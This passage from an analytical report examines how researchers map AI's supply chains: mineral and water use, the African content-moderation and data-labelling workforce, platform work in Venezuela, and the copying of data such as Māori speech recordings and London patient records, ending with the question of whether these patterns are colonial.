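It makes sense to compare metal use with world output because metals trade on world markets, but water use should be compared with the local supply that communities depend on. In Cerrillos and the Atacama, people know roughly how much water companies take or planned to take, but not how much is available. In Querétaro, the figure for the data centres' consumption is missing. A company that wants to show that its share is small could start by publishing how much water it uses.

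### Which countries are on which side?

China fits neither side of the divide that critical mapmakers often draw between a poor South that supplies value and a rich North that receives it. Chinese companies own a large part of the Congo's cobalt mines and refine roughly three quarters of the world's cobalt, and Chinese investors hold a stake in the Chilean lithium producer SQM. The profit from Congolese ore may therefore go first to Luoyang, the Chinese city where the mining company CMOC has its headquarters, before any battery reaches California.

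A map that shows producing countries as passive suppliers would understate their governments' power. In February 2025 the Democratic Republic of Congo stopped exporting cobalt to push up the price, and in October it switched to quotas. Its limit for 2026 is 96,600 tonnes, less than half of what the country mined in 2024. China began to require licences for gallium exports in 2023, banned sales to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. Such measures can keep more of the value in the country, but they don't necessarily help people who live near the mines. When Chile's government presented a national lithium strategy in 2023, the Council of Atacameno Peoples rejected it because the communities had had too little say.

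Similar conflicts take place inside rich countries. *Follow the Thing* (Valdivia, 2026) reports that Taiwan's government put the water supply of chip factories ahead of farming during a severe drought in 2021. TSMC uses 260,000 cubic metres of water a day, about eighteen times what Google had planned for Cerrillos. Many of Taiwan's chip workers are migrants from Indonesia, Vietnam, the Philippines and Thailand, so the division between richer and poorer countries can exist within a single factory. In Spain, the group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("your cloud is drying up my river") opposes Meta's planned data centre near the Tajo.

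Indigenous land may be a better guide than national income to where minerals are mined. Valdivia cites research by Owen and colleagues, who found that at least 60% of the land used to extract minerals for green technology belongs to Indigenous and rural communities. Electronics contain some of the same minerals, including copper and tin. The Thacker Pass mine fits this pattern even though it is in a rich country, the United States. The ACLU and Human Rights Watch concluded that the mine's approval process violated the rights of local tribes.

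In October 2025 the American government bought a stake in Lithium Americas, the company developing the mine. Lipstein and Kneese link this purchase to Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals meant to reduce dependence on China, and to the Pax Silica declaration, in which the United States and selected partners agreed to build a supply chain for AI together. They also include American claims on resources in Greenland and Venezuela, and call the policy "resource imperialism". Participants in Arnez-Jordan and colleagues' workshop feared that countries competing for independence in chips would do more environmental damage than if they cooperated.

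Lipstein and Kneese write as campaigners who want opponents of data centres and mines to join forces. They argue that protests at mines have more effect, because a developer can move a data centre to another town but a mining company can't move the ore. That is probably true of mining companies, but it is less clear how such protests would affect AI. By their own figures, Thacker Pass is to supply lithium for 800,000 cars, and a company like Google needs so little lithium that it could outbid the car makers for what was left if protests cut the supply.

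## Mapping the people who do data work

Unlike mining, data work leaves no pits or evaporation ponds and hardly appears in customs records, so mapmakers depend on what outsourcing firms advertise and what workers disclose despite secrecy clauses in their contracts. Researchers in Switzerland and a union of moderators in Kenya used both sources to make the first map of the industry across Africa. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, Pidoux, Kypraiou and colleagues (2025) report that the industry has spread to 43 of the continent's 55 countries, though one company that may not do data work could account for most of that total.

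### A union looks for its members

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. The African Content Moderators Union brings together people who worked for outsourcing firms, moderating content for Facebook or TikTok or labelling text for ChatGPT. The union is not legally registered, which it attributes to government barriers. Its members have taken Meta, Facebook's owner, to court over conditions at subcontractors such as Sama.

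One member met Jessica Pidoux, who directs the Swiss data rights organisation PersonalData.IO, at a forum in the European Parliament. They planned a project and split the grant between their organisations. The project ran from August 2024 to March 2025, with online meetings of about an hour. The five members of the union's steering committee are among the paper's eight authors.

The union wanted to see the whole industry and find people elsewhere it could recruit. Former moderators started by naming the firms they knew. An outsider would have struggled to do this, because firms change their names and use job titles that don't mention moderation. For example, Majorel, which moderated TikTok videos in Nairobi, is now part of Teleperformance, and a moderator's official title may be "customer service representative".

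The researchers checked the workers' list against company websites and added to it. For each firm, they recorded its headquarters, offices in Africa and elsewhere, clients, and number of employees. They then plotted the results with kepler.gl, a web-based program for mapping geographical data.

The researchers wrote a multiple-choice questionnaire based on the members' experiences to find out whether those experiences were typical. The union circulated it through its networks, and 81 people replied.

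Finally, the team turned to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which lets people demand the personal data a company holds about them. The companies first objected that the law covers only European citizens. The team answered that Sama and Teleperformance both operate in Europe and transfer personal data across borders, and two former employees received their offer letters, contracts and extensions. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) have since used the same law to audit moderators' working conditions in Kenya and Nigeria. For a mapmaker, a contract is much better evidence than a website because it lists the employer, hours and pay, and the employer can hardly dispute a document from its own files.

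Workers' knowledge has limits too. According to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, Kenyans who labelled data for Remotasks did not know that the platform belonged to Scale AI, which supplies data to large technology firms.

### Three million employees

The team found 17 firms. Six have their headquarters in Africa, five in North America, four in Europe, and one each in the Middle East and South-East Asia. Pidoux and colleagues think the six in Africa include both local firms and international companies setting up regional bases, so they aren't necessarily all African-owned.

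Pidoux and colleagues found clients for only seven of the firms. Hugo, an American outsourcing firm, works for Google and Meta, and Sigma AI works for Nvidia and the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon. They conclude that African centres mainly serve companies in North America and Europe, not local markets. That is probably right for the large firms, but Realm Digital, with 100 employees, lists Standard Bank, the telephone company Vodacom and the supermarket chain Spar, all of which do a great deal of business in South Africa. A client list also shows only that a company bought something from the firm, which may have been a website rather than data work.

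Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives 43 of 55 countries as 79.6%, which is the result for 43 of 54. It puts the number of firms operating in Africa at ten and, shortly afterwards, at eight. The map's web page, *DATA4MODS*, lists 39 countries and 78 centres, which seems to be an earlier count. These discrepancies would not change the overall findings much.

The figure for AfricaShore is a more serious problem. Pidoux and colleagues list this outsourcing company as the largest, with 3,047,956 employees. Walmart, usually ranked as the world's largest private employer, has about 2.1 million. Africa's entire outsourcing industry for foreign clients had the equivalent of 1.2 million full-time jobs in 2024, according to African Business' *Africa’s outsourcing boom* (2024), and most of those were presumably in call centres.

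The likely explanation is in AfricaShore's own profile, which describes an outsourcing platform with "a network of 4 million professionals" in 37 countries. These are probably people who have registered with it or whom it could contact, not staff. The profile advertises IT consultants and project teams, and doesn't mention labelling or moderation. AfricaShore could still do data work, since the union's members say that firms routinely disguise it. The two clients named in the paper, the car parts maker Lear and the consultancy PwC, don't show whether it does.

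AfricaShore matters to the map because Pidoux and colleagues place it in 36 African countries. Other firms operate in some of the same countries, but the paper doesn't give the number of shared countries. Without AfricaShore, the map's total could be anywhere from eight countries, the number in which the paper places Teleperformance, to 43.

The figures for other large firms have a different fault. The paper gives "Teleperformance Nigeria" 410,000 employees. Teleperformance, now called TP, says it has just over 50,000 in 11 African countries, so the larger number must be its worldwide total. The 82,000 for "Majorel Kenya" also looks like a worldwide total, and Majorel is part of Teleperformance. Pidoux and colleagues warn that these are the companies' own estimates, but still use them to conclude that very large multinationals dominate the industry. That conclusion doesn't follow from worldwide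 headcounts made up largely of call centre staff.

How much these errors matter depends on who is using the map. A union organiser who follows up an incorrect location wastes an afternoon making calls, but a journalist who reports that data work has reached four fifths of Africa publishes a claim that nobody has established.

The map also can't show where the workers come from. The Sama contract belonged to a Nigerian whom the company moved to Nairobi. It promised a flight, a month's accommodation, an allowance equal to the first month's pay, and a yearly ticket home, which the worker says never came. Sama needed workers from other countries because its Facebook moderators in Nairobi had to cover at least 11 African languages, according to a *Time* article excerpted by MediaWell. A single dot in Nairobi therefore stands for people from several countries, some of whom may have gone home when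 the contract ended.

### Who answered the questionnaire

The questionnaire responses cover a much smaller area than the map. Of the 66 people who gave a location, 62 were in Kenya, two in Uganda and two in Ethiopia. None were in Nigeria, although the web page lists more centres there than in any other country.

Most of the 81 were also former workers, and 67 (83%) were unemployed. Pidoux and colleagues explain that people under contract feared reprisals. That fear is itself a finding, but it also means the answers describe conditions up to a few years ago, as remembered by people who had lost their jobs and heard about the survey through a union. People who had moved on to better jobs or were content at Sama were less likely to reply.

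Low pay was the most common complaint (56 people), followed by emotional stress (54), fear of speaking up (52), and sudden dismissal and lack of psychological support (47 each). The researchers had drawn up the list of complaints with the union, so the survey can show how many respondents shared the union members' problems but not what other problems they had.

The paper's evidence of routine overtime is less clear than it looks, because many of the long days were set by contract. Pidoux and colleagues point to the 38 people who worked more than eight hours a day, but 27 people had contracts for more than eight hours. Of the 31 people with contracts for six to eight hours, 12 worked longer. The two recovered contracts each require at least 45 hours a week, at whatever time of day or night the supervisor decides.

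People who did both moderation and data labelling seem to have been worse off. Their most common contract lasted less than three months, compared with six to twelve months for people who only moderated. Six of the 14 who answered the question on pay earned $250 a month or less. The small sample makes this evidence tentative, but it concerns the group whose work is closest to AI.

Sixty of the 81 moderated social media and had never labelled data. Pidoux and colleagues argue that they belong on a map of AI because moderators' decisions become examples for training automatic filters, and because companies such as Meta train language models on social media posts. The first reason is good, but the second is weaker, because Facebook would need moderators even if nobody trained a chatbot on its posts. Deciding how much moderation to attribute to AI is the same problem as deciding how much of a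 phone's lithium to attribute to it, except that nobody has attempted a percentage for moderation.

### Other ways to find data workers

In October 2026 Cunyan Ma, an undergraduate at Brown University in the United States, released an interactive world map. According to Brown University's *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026), the map links 13 data labelling companies to 141 of their customers and to 31 countries where they have sites. Ma took the customer data from existing databases and built her own database of the sites.

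Ma found sites in 31 countries worldwide, while the African map has 43 countries in Africa alone. She counted fewer firms and doesn't claim that her map is complete, but the contrast is another reason to doubt that all 43 countries have a data work centre.

Ma's map adds the customers, most of whom the African team could not find. But it can suggest links between customers and countries that don't exist. If a labelling company has 20 customers and sites in five countries, a reader can trace 100 routes through it, though the company may use only a few. Readers can misread the links to smelters in Nvidia's supply chain in the same way.

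Ma says she wants "to visualize the idea of AI colonialism", which she defines as the extraction of difficult, low-paid labour from the Global South for profit in the West. She therefore set out to illustrate the idea rather than test it. A test would also have to map labellers in places like Ohio or Poland and compare their pay. Like the union, she hopes workers will eventually use her map to find each other.

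A map of company sites leaves out people who work at home. Julian Posada of Yale University studied these workers by interviewing 38 data workers, analysing web traffic, and reading the instructions that platforms give to labellers. He planned to cover all of Latin America, but most of the workers he found were in Venezuela, so his research focused there.

*Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) tells the story of María and Rogelio, who had emigrated to Colombia, lost their incomes in the pandemic and gone back to Venezuela with their two children. Their 13-year-old son was the first to try the platform Hive. He labelled cars and road signs on an old school computer and eventually earned 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his first day, and soon the whole family was working. In December 2020 they earned $20 in one day, the most they ever made. A few months later, rates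 had dropped so far that they could no longer reach the $5 a week Hive required for a payout.

No company would have listed this family as a workplace, and no labour inspector would have found the boy. Web traffic data might have shown that many people in Venezuela were logging in, but not that some of them were children. The interviews also show that the geography of platform work changes quickly, so a map of it needs a date, preferably with the month. The family's work lasted about a year, and in March 2024 Remotasks, the other platform they used, abruptly shut down in several countries and left workers in Kenya and Nigeria without tasks.

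In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which the sociologist Milagros Miceli leads from Berlin, data workers do the research themselves. They choose what to investigate in their own workplaces and how to present it, such as in a report, a film or a comic. In 2024, Fasica Gebrekidan, a former moderator, wrote a report on mental illness and drug dependency among African moderators. Pidoux and colleagues don't report drug use among the complaints from their questionnaire. Gebrekidan knew to ask about it because she had done the job, and former colleagues were probably more willing to talk to her than to a stranger. But a collection of such inquiries can't show how common a problem is, because each worker picks a subject that matters to them.

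*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, maps the AI industry through the people in it. Each chapter follows someone with a different role, including a data annotator in Uganda who earns just over a dollar an hour, an engineer, a data centre technician, an investor and a union organiser. Following the investor is a good decision, because most maps of data work show the low-paid workers but identify those who profit only by a company name. The book offers less quantitative data. It is also not entirely independent of the 2023 report on Sama by Fairwork, a project that rates employers, because Graham and Cant worked on both. That report found unpaid overtime, short contracts, heavy surveillance and "a broader culture of fear".

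### Better than the alternatives?

Defenders of these jobs reply that they pay better than whatever else is available. Sama's executives like to say that the best help for poor countries is to "give work, not aid", and the company claims to have helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. The Kenyan government wants more of this work. In March 2026 its investment agency and the EU's delegation held an event to promote Kenya as an outsourcing centre, with Teleperformance among the speakers, as EEAS's *Kenya’s BPO Boom* (2026) reports. (EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

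The wage evidence from Kenya supports both sides, depending on what one compares it with.

| Evidence | Pay | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperformance contract | 30,000 shillings a month before tax | About twice a minimum wage of 15,202 shillings |
| Sama contract, with allowance | 60,000 shillings a month before tax | Nearly four times the same minimum |
| Questionnaire | $500 a month or less for 47 of 55 people | Average earnings of $590 |
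| Sama's labelling for OpenAI | $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax | A minimum of $1.52 for a Nairobi receptionist |

Kenya sets different minimum wages for different jobs, so the same industry can pay double one minimum and less than another. The minimum for general labourers in the largest cities is 15,202 shillings (about $118) a month. For receptionists it is $1.52 an hour, or nearly $300 a month for a 45-hour week. That is the fairer comparison for people who read and write English all day. But the usual claim that Sama paid less than the receptionists' minimum compares pay after tax with a minimum before tax, so it exaggerates the gap.

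The comparison with average earnings is also flawed, because the $590 figure probably describes formal jobs. Most Kenyans work informally, for instance as street traders or casual labourers, and typically earn less. A moderator on $400 a month could earn less than the official average but more than most of their neighbours. The questionnaire's pay figures leave out two people who preferred not to say what they earned.

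Better evidence would come from following people who wanted such a job and comparing those who got one with those who didn't. Economists at MIT did roughly this in Nairobi, using a lottery among applicants to Sama's training programme. Applicants offered both training and a job referral did better afterwards than those offered neither. This is the strongest evidence for Sama's side, because the two groups differed only by chance. The study measured work and earnings, but not how watching killings for nine hours a day affects people.

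The family in Venezuela also had good reasons to welcome the work, because it paid them in dollars in a country with runaway inflation. They told Posada that they were grateful for what the platforms had once provided, but that the work had become unsustainable.

Even if the pay is better than the alternatives, the client could be keeping far too much of the value. According to *Time*, OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the labelling, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the price also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. Some of the difference certainly went to real costs, but outsiders cannot tell how much without Sama's accounts. This figure matters more to a test of extractivism than another comparison with the minimum wage.

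Pidoux and colleagues stress that data workers, including the union's members, object to the conditions of the job rather than the job itself, and want others to recognise it as skilled. They borrow the idea of a "struggle for recognition" from the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who argued that people's sense of their own worth depends partly on whether others value their work. Moderators have to know local slang and politics, and some consider the ability to cope with disturbing material a professional skill that should earn more.

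Outsourcing firms often say they can't raise wages without losing the client. Pidoux and colleagues note from earlier research that better conditions seem possible when the client demands them. Fairwork (2025), which has set minimum standards for AI supply chains, argues that without global rules the companies get secure returns and the workers carry the risk. A firm that raises pay on its own may well lose the contract to a cheaper one. When Facebook's moderation in Nairobi moved from Sama to Majorel in 2023, two members of the union's committee lost their jobs, but a map would show only the move from one office in the city to another.

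### When the work goes to experts

Much of the data work shown on these maps involves tasks that most literate adults could learn in a few days, such as drawing boxes around cars. AI models now do many of these tasks. Developers increasingly want people who can write a difficult problem in law, medicine or programming and judge whether a model has solved it. In September 2025 the American company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists tenfold.

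This shift has reached the firms on the African map. One of the 17, Toloka, sends labelling to remote workers in Africa and owns Mindrift, a platform that recruits "AI trainers". The Rainforest Journalism Fund describes an investigation that collected thousands of Mindrift's job advertisements. The reporters found that Mindrift presents the work as highly skilled and flexible but pays little and guarantees no tasks. They argue that it hires far more people than it needs to look large enough to win contracts from technology companies.

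If they are right, the number of people registered with a platform is an even less reliable guide to how many are working than it was before. AfricaShore's three million "employees" may be an extreme case of a general problem. A better measure for a mapmaker would be the number of people paid last month, which platforms know but rarely publish.

Expert work also makes a map of wages look different from a map of workers. If a doctor in Boston gets $100 an hour to check medical answers, that doctor costs as much as more than 80 moderators under the Teleperformance contract, which works out at about $1.20 an hour. A map with dots sized by wages would soon show data work as mainly an American and European industry. Yet the number of workers in Nairobi might hardly change, because platforms still need moderators who understand Swahili or Amharic.

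Some of the experts who do data work live in poorer countries. Three quarters of Madagascar's data workers have a degree, and a Kenyan lawyer can grade a contract as well as an American lawyer can. A map should show whether a platform pays them the same as experts in rich countries. If the platform sets rates by workers' addresses, the old wage gap continues even in jobs officially classed as expert work. None of the maps records pay by country for the same task, although workers could collect this data by comparing the rates on their screens.

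The change may also make the union's demand harder to meet. Platforms that pay for expertise mostly recognise it by a degree or professional licence. A moderator who can tell an insult from a call to violence in Tigrinya has no such credential for that skill, and would probably still be listed in the company's records as a customer service representative.

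## Data and knowledge as things that are extracted

Data workers label recordings, photographs and posts that come from other people, most of whom did not sell them. Many critical mapmakers say that companies "extract" this material, as miners extract ore. The word is harder to defend for data than for ore, because copying a recording leaves the original in place.

### From a story to a service

Suppose an elder tells a story in te reo Māori, the Māori language, on a local radio station in New Zealand. The station puts the recording online, and a technology company uses it to build a transcription service.

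| Step | What happens | What people can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The station turns a live telling into a sound file | The elder no longer chooses the audience |
| Copying | The company downloads the file | The station no longer knows who holds it and can't recall it |
| Pooling | The company mixes it with thousands of hours of other speech | The story loses its link to the speaker, the place and any conditions on its use |
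| Training | Engineers adjust a model to fit the whole pool | The family can ask for the file back, but can't easily remove its effect on the model |
| Selling back | The company charges for transcription | Māori customers pay for something their elders helped to make, and the company decides which spelling or dialect is correct |

People may accept some of these losses. The elder presumably agreed to be on the radio, so the dispute begins with copying. *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* (Husband, 2026) reports that AI companies used well-known New Zealand and Australian songs without permission. The musicians' dispute also begins with copying, because they had released the songs for people to hear but not for AI training.

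A mine is visible on satellite images, but copying an archive leaves no visible change in the original. A mapmaker can show the copying by drawing each copy as a new point and labeling the line to it with the date, what the recorded speakers agreed to, and what the new holder may do with the copy. A line in the other direction can show what came back, such as money or a free service. Gigabytes are a poor basis for the thickness of these lines, since an hour of a rare dialect may matter more than a year of traffic footage.

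### A lens made of other people's knowledge

Vladan Joler, who drew the Echo diagram with Crawford, also diagrammed the middle of this process with the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli. *The Nooscope manifested* (Pasquinelli and Joler, 2021) compares machine learning to an optical instrument, a comparison borrowed from Leibniz. The name "Nooscope" combines Greek words for knowledge and looking. In the diagram, the training data projects a beam of light, the algorithm compresses it, and the finished model is a lens that bends it on the way back to the world. The parts of the system are in the centre, with human biases on the left and technical limits on the right.

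Pasquinelli and Joler distinguish bias that already exists in society, bias that people add when they choose and label data, and bias that the algorithm adds when it compresses the labelled data. They illustrate the labelling problem with ImageNet. Its makers downloaded millions of pictures from sites such as Flickr, took categories from an existing database of English words, and paid online workers a few cents per task to match the pictures to the categories. Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen later found about a hundred pictures of people under the heading "failure, loser, nonstarter, unsuccessful person".

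Pasquinelli and Joler's argument about compression is less convincing. They treat the ratio between the size of a dataset and the size of a model trained on it as a partial measure of distortion. ImageNet takes up about 150 gigabytes, and Inception v3, a Google model trained on it, takes up 92 megabytes, or about 1,600 times less. But the model only has to classify pictures, not store them, and a small model can be more accurate than a large one. Google's DeepDream experiment is better evidence of distortion. When an engineer ran a classifier backwards to generate images of dumbbells, they had a human arm attached, because the model had learned the arms that happened to be in the photographs as part of the object.

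Pasquinelli and Joler call the whole process "knowledge extractivism" because they think data sets mainly record skill. Labelled street scenes, for example, contain some of what drivers know about roads. They also call AI "a map of the territory without community access and community consent", a phrase that would describe the forest maps of Kalimantan equally well.

Their diagram has no places, owners or payments, so it shows how meaning changes along the way but not who gains from it. They were also writing about models from around 2020, so their claim that machine learning can only improvise within its training data may not hold for current systems.

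### Governments that buy, and records nobody keeps

Paola Ricaurte, of the Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, adapts the colonial matrix of power to data in *Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência*, the Portuguese version of a 2019 article. She objects to three assumptions behind the enthusiasm for data: that data reflects reality, that analysing it gives the most valuable knowledge, and that the results lead to better decisions. People who make all three assumptions have little reason to ask a community what it knows.

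Ricaurte divides data extraction into collection, storage, analysis and use, and names companies at each stage. For example, the credit agency Equifax collects data, Amazon's cloud business stores it, and Palantir analyses it. The customers include governments and universities, some of them in formerly colonised countries. She calls this internal colonisation, a term from the Mexican sociologist Pablo González Casanova. A programme to connect Indigenous villages to the internet may be generous, but it also creates a new source of data, and governments rarely ask the villagers what they want from it. Ricaurte concludes that researchers need a more detailed map of data flows, infrastructure, markets and communities.

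Her main example concerns data that the state failed to collect. María Salguero, a geophysicist in Mexico City, has used daily press reports since 2016 to map cases of women killed because of their gender. By January 2018 her map had more than 3,800 cases, compared with 1,500 in official figures. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Salguero includes probable cases, but she also misses every killing that no newspaper covered.

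Ricaurte doesn't trace the missing records to colonial rule, so the example is stronger evidence of neglect than of coloniality. The example still helps mapmakers, because a map that shows only where companies take data would leave out people who need a record of what happened to them.

### 1.6 million patients in London

Data extraction can also happen inside a former imperial capital. In autumn 2015 the Royal Free, a group of public hospitals in London, gave identifiable patient records to DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google. The hospitals' doctors had approached DeepMind about an app, later called Streams, that would warn staff of sudden kidney injury, which is linked to 40,000 deaths a year in Britain.

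*Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) found that the Royal Free's transfer of patient data to DeepMind went far beyond kidney patients. According to the Royal Free, acute kidney injury affects about one in six in-patients, but the transfer covered more than five years of admissions and blood tests and included people who had come in with a broken bone. The hospitals did not ask patients for consent or tell them about the transfer, and the public learned its extent from *New Scientist* in April 2016.

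Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), put the number of patients at about 1.6 million. It ruled in *Royal Free* (2017) that the hospitals had broken the law, partly because they had not adequately informed those patients. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*, the ICO imposed no fine and let the hospitals keep using the app while they fixed the problems. The commissioner also considered DeepMind only a processor, a firm that handles data on a client's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind had enough discretion to share legal responsibility. DeepMind formally complained to the journal about their article, according to Kun's *Editorial DeepMind* (2018).

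The case clearly shows that records were copied and pooled without the patients' knowledge, but not that anyone trained a model on them. DeepMind said that Streams used no AI and only applied a standard health service formula. However, the contract allowed tools for any illness and did not rule out AI.

DeepMind's agreement with Moorfields, a London eye hospital, involved more of the steps of extraction. Moorfields supplied a million anonymised eye scans, with research approval, and DeepMind trained models on them and kept the algorithms. A map should record whether a company followed the proper procedure separately from how much value it took, because a company can follow the procedure and still take most of the value, or break the rules on consent without extracting much.

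### What the hospital still had

The Royal Free still had all its records after the transfer. Cobalt in one battery can't be used in another at the same time, but one set of scans can train a thousand models and still be available to doctors, which makes it what economists call a non-rival good. This is a serious problem for the comparison with colonialism. In BigDataSur's *Some thoughts on decolonizing data*, Ulises Mejias bases his case for data colonialism on colonialism's historical function, "which was to dispossess", and it isn't obvious that copying dispossesses anyone. Refusing to share the records would also have harmed patients if sharing them would have led to a kidney alert that saved lives.

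Defenders of the comparison can reply that people lose control of their information. A patient, Mr Prismall, tested this in the English courts by suing Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. To represent everyone, he could claim only for what they had all lost, which was that control. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains why the Court of Appeal rejected the claim. The judges had to consider the patient with the weakest case, who might have come in once for something trivial and then posted about it on social media. That patient would probably lose, so the joint claim failed.

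Despite the ruling, English courts can award damages for loss of control when someone misuses private information, as 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* notes. But patients would have to prove their cases one by one, and few would pay a lawyer to do so. The reply holds for medical records, sacred stories and anything else that people share on conditions, but it is weak for a newspaper article that anyone could already read.

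Handing over data weakens the giver's bargaining power only if the data is scarce, so someone who shared one more holiday photograph had none to lose. Powles and Hodson accept that hospitals that give records to DeepMind can still give them to others, but they expect rivals to become less willing and able to catch up. Their evidence was anecdotal, but the reasoning is sound for Moorfields, which saw more patients than any other eye hospital in Europe or the United States. It could have asked for a stake in the product, or free use across the health service, before handing over the scans.

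A singer loses income if a song generator competes with the singer's own records, but most people would receive only a tiny payment for their share of a large data set. Ricaurte rejects individual payment for a different reason, that it would put even more of life up for sale.

The remaining reply is about authority over meaning. The people labeled "loser" in ImageNet kept their photographs and may not have wanted to sell them, but they lost the chance to dispute a description that others could use. This reply doesn't depend on scarcity or price, though the harm is small until someone acts on the label.

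The objection is therefore weakest against the claims about control and authority over meaning, because neither involves using anything up. Surveying is a closer comparison than mining. The officials who mapped Kalimantan's forest removed no trees, but their categories helped them decide who could use the forest.

### Seven minutes of speech each

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance summarized it in the CARE principles: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance meant them to complement the FAIR principles, which help scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Researchers can follow FAIR fully without asking whether the people concerned want the data reused, which CARE requires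 them to do, although it doesn't specify who may answer for a community.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio and technology charity, belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand. It had decades of recordings of native speakers but too few people with the skill and time to transcribe them. Software could transcribe them, but only after being trained on Māori speech with matching text.

Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud, and in ten days more than 2,500 people read over 200,000 of them, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. That produced more than 300 hours of speech, or about seven minutes per person. No company would pay much for seven minutes of speech, but *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) reports that the combined recordings were enough to build the first speech recogniser for te reo Māori.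 This difference in value is a good practical argument for bargaining as a group. The system now reaches 92% accuracy for te reo and 82% for speech that mixes it with English, according to *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026).

Te Hiku Media protects the recordings with its *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The licence makes Te Hiku the guardian of the speech people give, and Te Hiku may use it only in ways that fit Māori values and help the language. Organisations that submit their own recordings for transcription remain the guardians of those recordings. In *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), the technologist Amber Craig likewise describes information as a living treasure to look after rather than own.

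Te Hiku chose not to open everything to everyone. It wrote in the licence that if it did, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally". Kwet saw free software licences as a way for poorer countries to escape foreign owners, but free access also helps whoever has the most computers. Te Hiku itself benefited from openness, since it built its first recogniser with DeepSpeech, a free program.

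People who contributed their speech can see what they got in return. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) shows that, besides transcription, Te Hiku has built a tool that gives learners feedback on their pronunciation as they read a sentence aloud. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Te Hiku's next project, Papa Reo, as a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build their own tools.

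However, a licence only works if others respect it. OpenAI's 2022 paper on Whisper, its speech recognition model, lists 1,381 hours of Māori among the audio the company took from the internet, over four times what Te Hiku collected in its campaign. Te Hiku has since called Whisper a case study in colonisation in a published critique, but the model is still trained on those recordings.

Funding is another weak point. According to a media release from RNZ, the public broadcaster, New Zealand's government agreed to fund Papa Reo for seven years from 2020, so that grant is nearly over. A separate Māori voice model relies on a year of hosting and computing donated by a local company. Its developer, Te Taka Keegan, wants the model's guardians to be the three iwi of the woman who lent her voice, rather than his university.

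The arrangement would be hard to copy at the Royal Free because the 1.6 million patients have only a hospital in common, whereas iwi have members, leaders and a shared interest in their language. Powles and Hodson also favour trusted institutions that return value to a whole community. They suggest that hospitals could play this part, although in this case the hospital itself gave the records away.

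### Who is "data rich"?

Governments and companies sometimes describe poorer countries as "data rich", meaning that their populations could supply a lot of data. An article in *Forbes México* that Ricaurte quotes called Mexico a low-yield data mine because the country collected little data for its size and exploited even less.

In *Data Rich* (Hao, 2026), an interview given before an AI summit in India, Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book on OpenAI, argues that this language invites countries to repeat their colonial history. She sympathises with governments that have little capital and offer data, minerals and labour in exchange for a say in AI, but thinks this gives rich countries more power. She quotes Te Hiku's leaders, Keoni Mahelona and Peter-Lucas Jones, who say that colonisers took Māori land and tried to sell it back, and that companies are now doing the same with data. Carnegie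 Endowment (2024) also notes that AI companies both collect data and sell products in developing countries, though this doesn't show that the customers are the people who supplied the data.

Writers from the Global South use the phrase with pride in a Taipei Times (2025) opinion piece. They look forward to a "data-rich, community-driven and inclusive" form of AI led from cities such as Accra and Jakarta, and want countries to share resources and use local computers. Hao's objection applies much less to a country that trains its own models on its recordings than to one that exports them.

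Hao wants most countries to build small, specialised models instead of imitating Silicon Valley. Te Hiku shows that this can work for a well-defined task. It is less clear how this would help someone in Nairobi who wants a general assistant that can draft a letter, explain a contract and check code. If local models can't do that, people will use American or Chinese ones and remain dependent on them.

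The available figures suggest that most countries outside the English-speaking world are not rich in the data that developers use. About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English. In 2024 Meta reported that just over 5% of the training data for its Llama 3 model was in other languages, covering more than 30 of the world's roughly 7,000. These figures are several years old, and they measure language rather than place, since an English sentence may come from Lagos or Leeds. Published figures can also be wrong. The Whisper paper reports that most of the audio labelled Welsh in one part of its data was English that software had misidentified, and some of the 1,381 hours labelled Māori may also be English.

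People who speak small languages complain both that companies take their data and that AI works poorly for them. Both complaints can be true, because a company may copy every Māori recording it finds and still have too few to make a good product. It then needs more recordings from the speakers, who can set conditions for any that are not already online, as Te Hiku did.

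## Is the pattern colonial?

Many makers of critical maps use them to support an argument that they seldom set out in full. In steps, it goes like this:

1. AI companies and their suppliers take materials, labour and data from poorer regions on unequal terms.
2. These flows follow routes that colonial rule laid down.
3. The companies justify the taking in ways that resemble colonial justifications.
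4. AI therefore belongs to a colonial order, in more than a metaphorical sense.

Whether the pattern is literally colonial depends mainly on the claim about routes. Unequal terms and familiar justifications show only that AI production is like colonialism, since similar practices can arise independently. But if the flows run where they do because of colonial rule, the present arrangement descends from the old one and is literally colonial.

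### Unequal terms

Terms are unequal when one side would lose much less than the other by walking away from a deal. Data work fits this description. The Venezuelan family in Posada's study had to earn $5 a week before Hive would pay them, and they had no say in that minimum. Posada argues that platforms depend on existing inequalities. Venezuela's inflation, which Hive didn't cause, is a large part of why a family there would spend a day labelling road signs for a few dollars.

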